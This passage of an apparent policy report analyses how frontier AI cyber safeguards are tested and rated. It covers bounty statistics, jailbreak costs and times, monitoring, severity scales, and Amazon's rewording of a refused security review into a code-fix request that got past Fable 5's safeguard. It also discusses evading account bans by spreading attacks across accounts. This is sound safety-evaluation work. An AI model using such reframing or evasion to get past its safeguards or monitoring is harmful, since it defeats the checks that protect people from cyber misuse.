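A second proposal, made by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), concerns the government's own tests. Under the June 2 order, the head of the NSA helps set the standard for dangerous cyber abilities and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

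Liu's assessors would be well placed to check a company but less well placed to check the government, because the Defense Department would designate them and already has contracts with them. The department had also called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, an assessor would need to be independent of both sides. A panel with members that each side accepts might be, though it would take longer to assemble.

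Assessors also need a common method, because without one, two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same classifier. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across companies. The report is about biology, but AISI's warning about comparing its Fable 5 results with those for other models suggests that cyber has the same problem.

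### What attackers could learn

The obvious objection is that disclosure helps attackers. A published jailbreak that works gives them instructions to follow, and a classifier's exact rules would show them what to avoid saying. Hickok acknowledges the government's version of this argument, that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits it can and can't detect.

The objection holds for those details, but much of what the critics want to know isn't dangerous. A developer can publish its claim, the risk it accepts, which version it tested, who the testers were, how long they worked and how often they succeeded. An attacker gains very little from learning that six people spent 200 hours testing a classifier and completed 3% of their tasks.

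Developers can restrict the dangerous material to cleared evaluators. These evaluators would need the successful jailbreaks, the harmful test tasks, the classifier's rules and a sample of its training data. They would also need a log of every block and a version of the model without safeguards, to measure how much the safeguards reduce what it can do. The log would have met Kapoor's objection even if Anthropic had hidden its notices from ordinary users. A developer might have a reason to hide them, because people probing the classifier can learn from a notice that it has caught them.

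De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the government has long published the technical thresholds in export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI by publishing the abilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests secret. AISI likewise accepts that developers needn't share every detail with everyone, and suggests publishing a redacted version of the safeguard case.

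The same arrangement would have worked when the government became alarmed in June. A few cleared testers from outside both the Commerce Department and Anthropic could have tried Amazon's technique and published a verdict without describing the technique.

Outside evaluation can persuade people only if the evaluators are free to publish their conclusions in their own words. The public heard about CAISI's favorable verdict on Fable 5 from Anthropic, which is a poor way to learn what an independent tester thinks. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by Anthropic's Sam Bowman, describes a better precedent, from a report on the different risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes. The report's reviewers wrote their own assessment, and because they disagreed on some details, their agreement that the risk was very low is more informative than unqualified praise.

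Requiring clearance shrinks the pool of testers. Some of the people best at breaking AI safeguards are hobbyists or live abroad, and many of them would never get a clearance or want one. Developers therefore still need public bounties alongside the confidential review.

### What a convincing case must contain

- A claim that names the model version, the attackers, the harm, the period covered and the amount of risk the developer accepts.
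- A baseline that shows what the same attackers could do without the model.
- A stated reason why each piece of evidence supports the sub-claim it sits under.
- Tests of the safeguards that will actually ship, by people at least as capable as the attackers and with no stake in the result.
- Records that let testers tell a block from a failure.
- Findings that would defeat the case, written down before release, with a deadline for acting on them.
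- The best argument against the case, written by someone other than its authors, and the developer's answer.
- Enough material for cleared outsiders to repeat the main tests, and permission for them to publish what they conclude.

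## What follows when testers find no universal jailbreak

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,000 hours of attempts. This null result is some evidence that universal jailbreaks were rare, but a thousand hours of searching rules out less than one might expect.

### What 1,000 clean hours rule out

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour, and success in one hour doesn't depend on what happened in the others. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is

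*e*^(−*λT*).

The higher the rate, the luckier a developer has to be to get a clean test. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate they can't rule out is about

3/*T* per hour.

If a 1,000-hour test finds no universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003 per hour, or one every 333 hours. Outsiders who then spend 100,000 hours attacking the released model could find up to 300. They might also find none, and the test result is consistent with both outcomes.

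This figure is called a 95% bound because, if jailbreaks were more common than one per 333 hours, a 1,000-hour test would have had a more than 95% chance of finding at least one. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that jailbreaks are rarer than that, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Someone who knows that testers broke every earlier system should be less reassured by a test that finds none than someone who doesn't.

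A longer test lowers the bound, but not fast enough to prove that a model is unbreakable. To show that 100,000 hours of outside effort had a 95% chance of finding nothing, a developer's own testers would need to work nearly six million hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That is about 3,000 people working full time for a year.

### Weak systems often pass short tests

The same formula gives the chance that a system passes a test of a given length:

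| True rate of universal jailbreaks | Passes 20 hours | Passes 100 hours | Passes 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 hours | 14% | Under 0.01% | Practically never |
| One per 100 hours | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| One per 1,000 hours | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| One per 10,000 hours | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

If testers find one jailbreak per 100 hours of work on a system, on average, they would find none in a 20-hour test 82% of the time, but outsiders who spent 100,000 hours on it would find about 1,000. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on its ransomware task for Anthropic, so its failure to break the classifiers is only weak evidence that they are robust.

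If five teams each test a system for 20 hours and find nothing, this is as strong evidence as one 100-hour test that finds nothing, provided the developer reports every test. If ten teams each tested the same weak system for 20 hours, about two would find a jailbreak. A developer that published only the other eight results would appear to have 160 hours of testing without a jailbreak.

### Why the assumptions fail

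The formula counts every tester's hour equally, but skill matters a great deal. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested flagship models from four companies for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They generated 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same techniques. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cyber. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%.

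If only 50 of the bounty's 1,000 hours came from people with that much skill, the bound for expert attackers is 3/50 per hour, or about one jailbreak every 17 hours. Computer time is even harder to convert into hours of expert work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, but putting that number into the formula would give a meaningless bound because nobody knows the conversion rate.

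Testers also share ideas. If ten people each spend 100 hours on variations of a trick they all read about on the same forum, they have explored little more than one of them would have alone. The bound should then be closer to one jailbreak per 33 hours than one per 333. After release, sharing helps attackers, because one person who finds a jailbreak can give it to everyone else. A single flaw is therefore enough, even though the 300 jailbreaks in the earlier calculation may all be the same flaw, found separately by 300 people.

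The bound applies only to the version that testers attacked. The public part of Anthropic's bounty used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5. FAR.AI did test Fable 5, but in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so its results don't show how the June safeguards would have performed. A developer also can't assume that a more capable successor will be harder to break. In UK AISI's comparison of models, scores on a standard capability benchmark explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack.

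Testers don't find jailbreaks at a constant rate either. They tend to find the easy ones first, and once the developer has fixed those, the rest take longer to find. A difficult attack may take days of work that produces nothing until the end, so a team that stops early can miss it and report a clean result. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that government testers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after deployment, and that sustained work helped them find the more complex ones. The testers also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. When safeguards are strong, later hours of testing may therefore be more valuable than the first.

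Testers have some advantages over real attackers. An attacker may lose an account halfway through a search, while testers often don't have to worry about bans. Anthropic also gave the government testers unprotected models, internal documents and live classifier scores, none of which an ordinary customer gets. If people with those advantages find no universal jailbreak, that is stronger evidence for the safeguards than a reader would conclude from the hours of testing alone.

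### When one team finds nothing and another succeeds

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks AISI reported, which may partly explain FAR.AI's result, though AISI expected further testing to uncover similar attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with a cyberattack.

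The two teams were looking for different things. FAR.AI was checking whether models met a minimum standard, and an expert who spends a day on a model that meets it can still jailbreak it. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they cost too much to run on that scale, although its report says they can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

Testers can also miss a universal jailbreak if successful attacks are graded as failures. Timm and colleagues used automated graders, and when people checked a sample, the graders had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall, 33% in biology and 11% in cyber. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The graders did better than that in at least some cases, since they recorded ten universal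 biology jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. But they could have missed others, so finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber.

The human check gives some support to the clean results for the strongest models. Reviewers read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks. Those were earlier models, though, and by the rule of three, 100 clean responses are still consistent with a success rate of up to 3%.

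### How long AISI's experts needed

The best public evidence on how long skilled people take to defeat these safeguards is in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. AISI's experts broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. They took more than seven hours to break the second system's, and had to develop a new attack. A UK government announcement described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

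The second system's safeguards were probably better, but how much better is very uncertain. If each time came from a single search and jailbreaks were found at a constant rate, the 95% range for the true ratio would be from just over 1 to about 1,600. AISI's description of the work is more convincing than the ratio, because a system that can be broken with a public attack is plainly weaker than one that requires a new attack.

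The Trends Report also says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, its experts got answers to forbidden questions that were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. The report covers models released up to October 2025.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his AISI team's work, Davies showed that the time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject and the developer. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

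| What AISI's experts attacked | Type of request | Time they needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a public attack |
| A leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over seven hours, with a new attack |
| One model, two types of request | Biological misuse, then other harms | About five hours, then about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different developers | Not specified | From about 30 minutes to about five hours |
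| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Cyber | A few hours for single answers and about two more days for some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| GPT-5.6 before its July 2026 launch | Cyber | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some within hours |

The table doesn't establish a trend. The experts needed hours in both 2025 and 2026, but the earlier tests mostly asked for answers about biology, while the later ones also involved long cyber tasks. AISI's list of red-team posts through September 28, 2026, has no title that suggests an updated comparison. The public record doesn't show whether the best safeguards have become harder to defeat since the Trends Report.

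Davies also said that his team's attacks had become more sophisticated each time developers improved their defenses. If so, safeguards that took seven hours to break in a later test could be stronger than safeguards that took seven hours in an earlier one, because the attackers had improved.

### Measuring the cost to defeat

On a pass-or-fail test, the system that lasted 10 minutes and the one that lasted seven hours both fail. The difference matters because many people who would try for 10 minutes would not spend a day. The number of hours a jailbreak takes can also be used directly in Clymer and colleagues' estimate of how many attackers would persist long enough to succeed.

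Measuring how long attackers need to find a universal jailbreak also gives developers a better incentive. On a pass-or-fail test, a developer does best to stop early, because each extra hour can only turn a pass into a fail. If the developer instead reports a minimum time, each extra hour without a jailbreak raises the minimum it can report. After 1,000 such hours it can claim that attackers need at least 333 hours on average, and after 3,000 it can claim at least 1,000.

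Timm and colleagues measured the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, which averaged $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated a minimum cost using the rule of three, which in effect allows for as many as three successes where none were found. They concluded that an attacker searching the same way would probably have to spend more than $14,200.

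The same $14,200 appears in their results for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the search also found no universal jailbreak. The figure therefore seems to reflect how much they searched, and it doesn't show that Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's. A lower bound means that a jailbreak probably costs at least that much to find, but the actual costs for two models with the same bound could be very different.

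Dollar figures also depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the results, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in cyber at $24. The technical report also gives a more careful estimate of $206, which includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and doesn't count near-duplicates as separate discoveries. Changing the assumptions did not change the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the prices.

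Both figures leave out much of what a real attacker would pay, because they cover only the cost of using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For a criminal group with its own tools, even $14,200 might be a minor expense. According to the announcement itself, surviving the tests was "not a certificate of safety".

A refusal rate is less informative than an estimate of how much effort a jailbreak takes, because attackers can try again. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring. To estimate the effort required, OpenAI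 would have to test how long a persistent attacker needs to get past the refusals, classifiers and monitoring together.

### What the developer must add about monitoring

Once attackers find a jailbreak, they can keep using it until the developer fixes it. The risk therefore depends on how long each jailbreak works as well as on how hard it is to find.

Return to the 300 jailbreaks that outsiders might find in 100,000 hours, and suppose those hours are spread evenly over a year. A new jailbreak then appears about every 29 hours. If *n* is the number of new jailbreaks per day and each works for *D* days, attackers have at least one working jailbreak for this share of the time:

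1 − *e*^(−*nD*).

If the developer detects and fixes each jailbreak within an hour, attackers have a working one about 3% of the time. If it takes a day, they have one 56% of the time, and if it takes a week, almost always. The same 1,000-hour test that finds no universal jailbreak could therefore be consistent with low or high risk, depending on how fast the developer responds.

To support a claim of low risk, a developer would need to report how long a working jailbreak typically goes unnoticed and how long a repair takes. It should measure detection time separately from repair time, because a developer can fix a reported jailbreak quickly and still miss one that attackers keep secret. Counting only the attacks that monitoring caught would make detection look faster than it is. Unannounced tests avoid this bias if the developer also counts the jailbreaks that nobody noticed.

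The repair also has to cover variants of the attack. After government testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attacks. If it had blocked only that one, attackers might have made a small change and continued, and the jailbreak would then have lasted much longer than the developer's repair time suggested.

Monitoring can also interrupt an attacker's search. Suppose an attacker needs 333 hours on average to find a jailbreak, but the developer bans suspicious accounts after 10 hours on average. If jailbreaks and bans occur at constant rates and a ban doesn't slow the attacker's progress, each account has about a 3% chance of finding a jailbreak before it is banned, so the attacker will need about 34 accounts on average. Getting that many is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity, but a minor one if each takes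 five minutes to open. The separate test of identity checks that Clymer and colleagues propose would show how hard it is to get new accounts.

An attacker can also divide the search among many accounts so that none looks suspicious. OpenAI says its automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations. This should help, but a developer would need to test it with attackers who deliberately spread out their work.

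UK AISI argues that safeguards are useful even if they eventually fail, because the delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", gives defenders time to prepare for misuse. If a cyberattack requires weeks of help from the model, a jailbreak that takes a lot of effort to find and stops working within a day might pose little risk. If a single answer could cause serious harm, the developer has to show that even one successful jailbreak is too difficult for the attackers it is worried about. A short test can't show this, even if it finds no jailbreaks.

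## How serious a reported jailbreak is

Since someone will eventually find a jailbreak, officials need a way to tell a trivial one from a dangerous one. Counting jailbreaks doesn't show how dangerous each one is. The security vendor 0DIN tries its catalog of known jailbreaks on new models. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, although the June shutdown cut the Fable 5 test short. The drop suggests that Anthropic's safeguards were improving, but one of the 11 that worked on Fable 5 could be more dangerous than all 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, depending on what it unlocked.

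On June 26, two weeks after the government acted on Amazon's finding, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wrote that the finding's exact severity was still contested.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Most of what the public knows about the study comes from Katie Moussouris, the security executive Anthropic asked to review it. Amazon has said little, and a spokesman declined to share details of the company's discussions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

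Moussouris described the study in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, when she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source software with publicly known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused to do. When they asked the models to repair the code instead, Fable 5 complied. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned the output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

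A model may recognize a publicly known flaw because people wrote about it before the model was trained, so spotting it may take little skill. A flaw planted after training can't have appeared in the training data, so the model has to find it by analyzing the code. But either kind of flaw can be easy to find, so the study could show that the safeguard failed without showing how much an attacker could then get from Fable 5.

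It would help to know how Mythos and Opus responded to the first request and how many flaws each model found, but Moussouris doesn't say. If Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, had found many more flaws than Fable 5 did after the rewording, some of Fable 5's protection would still have been working.

Her description of the output also differs from Anthropic's. She writes of scripts that test patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. They may be describing the same thing. A script that tests a patch often has to try the attack and confirm that it no longer works. On unpatched software, the same script demonstrates the exploit. A real attack would still have to reach the target, get around its other defenses and do something useful for the attacker.

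Anthropic's first public description, quoted in the Washington Examiner, mentioned only a few "previously known and relatively minor" vulnerabilities. "Previously known" fits vulnerabilities in the open-source code better than the planted flaws, which only Amazon's researchers knew about.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

When Anthropic repeated the work, it named three weaker models that could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and it named eight, including Haiku 4.5.

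The difference may matter, because writing a demonstration is easier once somebody has pointed out the flaw. Haiku 4.5 appears only on the longer list, so it may have needed that help. Anthropic doesn't say what it told the models, how many attempts they had or whether their safeguards were on.

The number of attempts matters because a model that "could find" a flaw might find it nearly every time or only rarely. Suppose Fable 5 finds a certain flaw 90% of the time and a weaker model finds it 10% of the time (invented figures). An attacker using the weaker model would need nine times as many attempts on average, and would have to work out which of its answers are wrong. The replication makes a large uplift from this finding unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

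By June 15, about 100 other security experts had signed the open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). Alex Stamos organized it, and the signers included people from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos. They wrote that GPT-5.5, the latest Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could all review code for flaws much as Amazon had seen Fable 5 do. But Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not read the paper, so the letter is informed opinion about current models and doesn't count as a second replication.

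The signers also claimed that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and writing exploits. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own tests, in which Mythos 5 wrote a working Firefox exploit ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The signers needed only the narrower claim that Amazon's finding used none of the model's unusual abilities. Kahn makes this point, noting that Mythos stood out because it could chain several flaws into a whole attack by itself, and that the jailbreak Moussouris described did not give users access to that ability.

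The replication also can't show whether the technique would have worked on harder code. It used only tasks that weaker models can do, so it couldn't reveal an advantage over those models.

### Ordinary defensive work or a failed safeguard

Moussouris denies that Amazon bypassed anything. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and she considers help with that work the most valuable thing an AI model can offer them. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees. He calls the episode absurd because coding models are supposed to fix bugs, and security flaws are the most important ones to fix.

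Moussouris also had experience with export controls that covered more than they were meant to. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among about 40 countries, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She spent years on the American expert group that helped win exemptions for defensive work.

Some officials distrusted the reviewer Anthropic chose. According to Kahn, Axios quoted a source who said that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that choosing her might have made the dispute worse. Her politics have no bearing on what the paper contains, and she sits on one of the Commerce Department's own technical advisory committees. A better reason to want a second reviewer is that Anthropic picked her.

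The opposing view is that the safeguard responded to the wording of the request more than to the task itself. Fable 5 refused to look for flaws when the researchers described the task one way, but did it when they described it another way. It had to find the flaws to fix them, so, as Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to find them. If finding these flaws was dangerous enough to refuse, the second answer was a failure; otherwise, the first refusal was needless.

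Anthropic responds that the first request fell in the safety margin, where it deliberately blocks some harmless work, so inconsistent treatment there is not a serious problem. The four classes in Anthropic's cyber policy support most of this, since finding flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk.

The exploit demonstration fits less well, because exploit-writing belongs to the high-risk class. Anthropic could reply that Amazon's researchers did part of the work by hand, or that the demonstration isn't very dangerous, since Haiku 4.5 can reproduce it. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern how much harm the output could do. By Anthropic's categories, at least one output still seems to have come from beyond the margin.

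An ordinary change of wording was enough to get a request through, which is also worrying. Anthropic most wants to block the discovery of flaws that only Fable 5 could find, but nobody has published a test of whether the same change would have worked on code containing such flaws.

So the safeguard's critics have a good point about its reliability, and Moussouris has a good point about the harm. Her claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior was less accurate, since Anthropic's new classifier blocks the specific technique almost every time. But the classifier also interrupts more routine coding, which fits her prediction that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders.

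### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software security has a common system for scoring the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AI developers had no equivalent in June, though a few people had tried to build one. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, for example, presents a system that scores jailbreaks by severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

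| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
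| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The first and third axes, capability gain and ease of weaponization, concern different skills. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower than one that helps experts. It also scores lower if many of its answers are wrong and only an expert can pick out the good ones. Ease of weaponization concerns skill in handling the AI model, so a jailbreak could help expert hackers a great deal and still be hard to operate.

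The rater starts with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the rater adds up the four scores to get a provisional level of CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Raters may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, nobody can fix it soon, or it is more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks. The ban on lowering stops a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one, but the developer can still choose low scores to begin with.

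*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples, one at each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A standard attack on a website's database, already explained in common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

### The same discovery in 2021 and today

Anthropic's other main example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021 in Log4j, which a vast range of software uses to record its own activity. In two versions, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find it at that time, so the capability gain is large and the scoring continues. In the third version, the model does the same thing today, when every scanner detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the result is CJS-0.

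The 2021 case also shows why raters need the power to raise a severity level. If a jailbreak revealed only Log4Shell and a trusted researcher kept the technique secret, it would score zero for both breadth and discoverability. Those zeros would lower its total even though the flaw affects computers all over the world. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers this case almost exactly, since it refers to a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

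The drop to zero makes sense for Log4Shell because defenders also know about the flaw and have had years to repair their systems. A model that finds it today therefore gives an attacker little help. This reasoning is weaker when the only change is that attackers have better tools.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

The scores below are this reference's own application of the draft scale, based on the public descriptions of Amazon's study.

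| Axis | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | Several flaws in different code, but only one exploit demonstration and no other type of attack | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponization | A simple request, followed by several manual steps | Middling |
| Discoverability | An everyday request that any programmer might make, and public by June 15 | Highest |

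The zero on the first axis ends the scoring, so the finding gets CJS-0. That rating matches the views of Moussouris and Anthropic, but it depends on Anthropic's replication and on counting only what Amazon's researchers extracted.

If either assumption is wrong, the rating could change a lot. For example, if a tester showed that the same technique made Fable 5 find flaws that no other available model could, the capability gain would be well above zero, and the other three scores would count as well. Discoverability would be at its maximum because people make this kind of request all the time, which is also why Moussouris found the order ridiculous. Her claim that nobody could fix the behavior would also support a higher rating, since Anthropic lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason to raise a level.

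Discoverability was harder to score on the day of the order. Amazon, Anthropic and the government were keeping the technique confidential, which supports a score of zero, but anyone might have stumbled on it, so the maximum was defensible too. Two careful raters could have chosen opposite ends of the scale, and the difference would not have mattered as long as they agreed that the capability gain was zero.

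An official could not have been sure of that on June 12, because Anthropic did not publish its replication until June 30. The official could have used the scale to decide which test to order first, but would have needed the test result to rate the jailbreak.

### A scale written by a party to the dispute

Anthropic's defense in June centered on the fact that other models could match Amazon's finding. Under the company's draft scale, that fact ends the scoring immediately. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, though it admits to knowing few of the specifics. It still describes Anthropic as bidding to write rules for the whole industry.

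The similarity doesn't prove bad faith. Researchers measured uplift against existing tools long before this dispute, and leaving out that comparison would be odd. Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is also helping to write the scale, although it is an investor in Anthropic. The rule against lowering a level also works against developers.

Who assigns the scores matters more. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argue in AI Frontiers that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstand red-teaming. FAR.AI tests models for several developers, and the two write that the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Both men support the CJS scale and want researchers to be able to appeal a developer's rating to an independent expert. If the developer then overruled the expert, its leaders would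 have to sign off on the decision, which would count in published statistics.

Adding up the scores can also rank a minor jailbreak above a serious one. In an invented example, a public trick that saves attackers a little time scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes, for a total of 10. A secret technique that gives expert-level help scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 6. Raters could raise the secret technique's level, but they could not lower the public trick's.

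Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that software security took two decades to learn the limits of severity scores. CVSS does not measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Research cited in the article found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

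The CJS scale has similar gaps. None of its axes covers whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, though that could be a reason to raise the level. The scale also leaves out what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak might do little harm in a customer service chatbot and a lot in a system that controls a company's servers.

### A baseline that keeps rising

Because the scale measures gain against current tools, many small gains could add up without ever affecting a rating. Suppose each new generation of models lets attackers work 20% faster than the last (an invented figure), and raters consider that too small to count. They would rate every jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers would be working about two and a half times as fast after five generations.

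If two rival models have the same dangerous ability and both can be jailbroken, each developer could argue that its own jailbreak is less serious because attackers could get the same help from the other model. This argument works only if raters count a jailbroken rival as an existing tool, so the scale should include a rule on whether they may.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had described the general problem a year earlier in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The report warned that a moving baseline could let risk grow gradually ("risk creep"). A fixed baseline avoids this, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The report did not settle which baseline to use.

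Raters could give each jailbreak two scores for capability gain, one measured against today's tools and one against the tools available on a fixed date. The first score would help an official decide whether withdrawing one model would reduce the danger. If the second kept rising while the first stayed near zero, that would be a sign that the whole industry was becoming more dangerous and that action against a single company would not help much.

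### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which has the same four components under slightly different names. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each component from zero to three. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood.

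The biggest improvement seems to be that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. If the ceiling works as described, an easy, public jailbreak that gives attackers little could no longer be rated above a serious one. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak rated zero isn't necessarily harmless, and says developers should deal with it through their usual policies and security ratings. That instruction is more useful than "informational" for a case like Amazon's, in which the safeguard had a real gap even if the output was ordinary.

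The framework still measures capability gain against a moving baseline. A score of zero means the jailbreak offers no improvement on existing models and tools, so a zero in 2028 could cover abilities that would have scored higher in 2026. A three, the top score, means the jailbroken model can attack about as well as one without safeguards. An official could use that definition to ask for a test that runs the jailbroken and unprotected versions of a model on the same tasks and compares the results.

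The Forum covers more of the industry than Anthropic's original group did, since OpenAI is a member. Kumari says in *Explained* that it aims for a common method of measuring attempts to bypass cyber safeguards. But its members are still the companies whose models the ratings concern. Resilient Cyber argued in the summer that a scale would have more credibility if it were housed at an organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and both Anthropic and the article's author are founding members of that project.

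None of these systems is a settled standard yet. At the end of November, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft. The Forum is taking comments on its version until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

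## What officials can and cannot see

Officials need test results to rate a jailbreak, and the developer holds most of them. Someone had to run the same requests on rival models and on a copy of Fable 5 without safeguards to learn how much Amazon's technique could do. Anthropic could run both tests on June 12, while officials depended on whatever access the company had given them.

### What each side knows

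| Information | Who has it | What the other side could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard test the developer ran, including those it dropped | Developer | Whether the published results are typical |
| The classifier's scores, rules and known weaknesses | Developer | How close a blocked request came to getting through |
| Usage logs | Developer | Whether anyone is already using a jailbreak |
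| Intelligence on criminal groups and foreign states | Government | Which attackers the safeguards have to withstand |
| Results of classified tests | Government | Why officials are alarmed |

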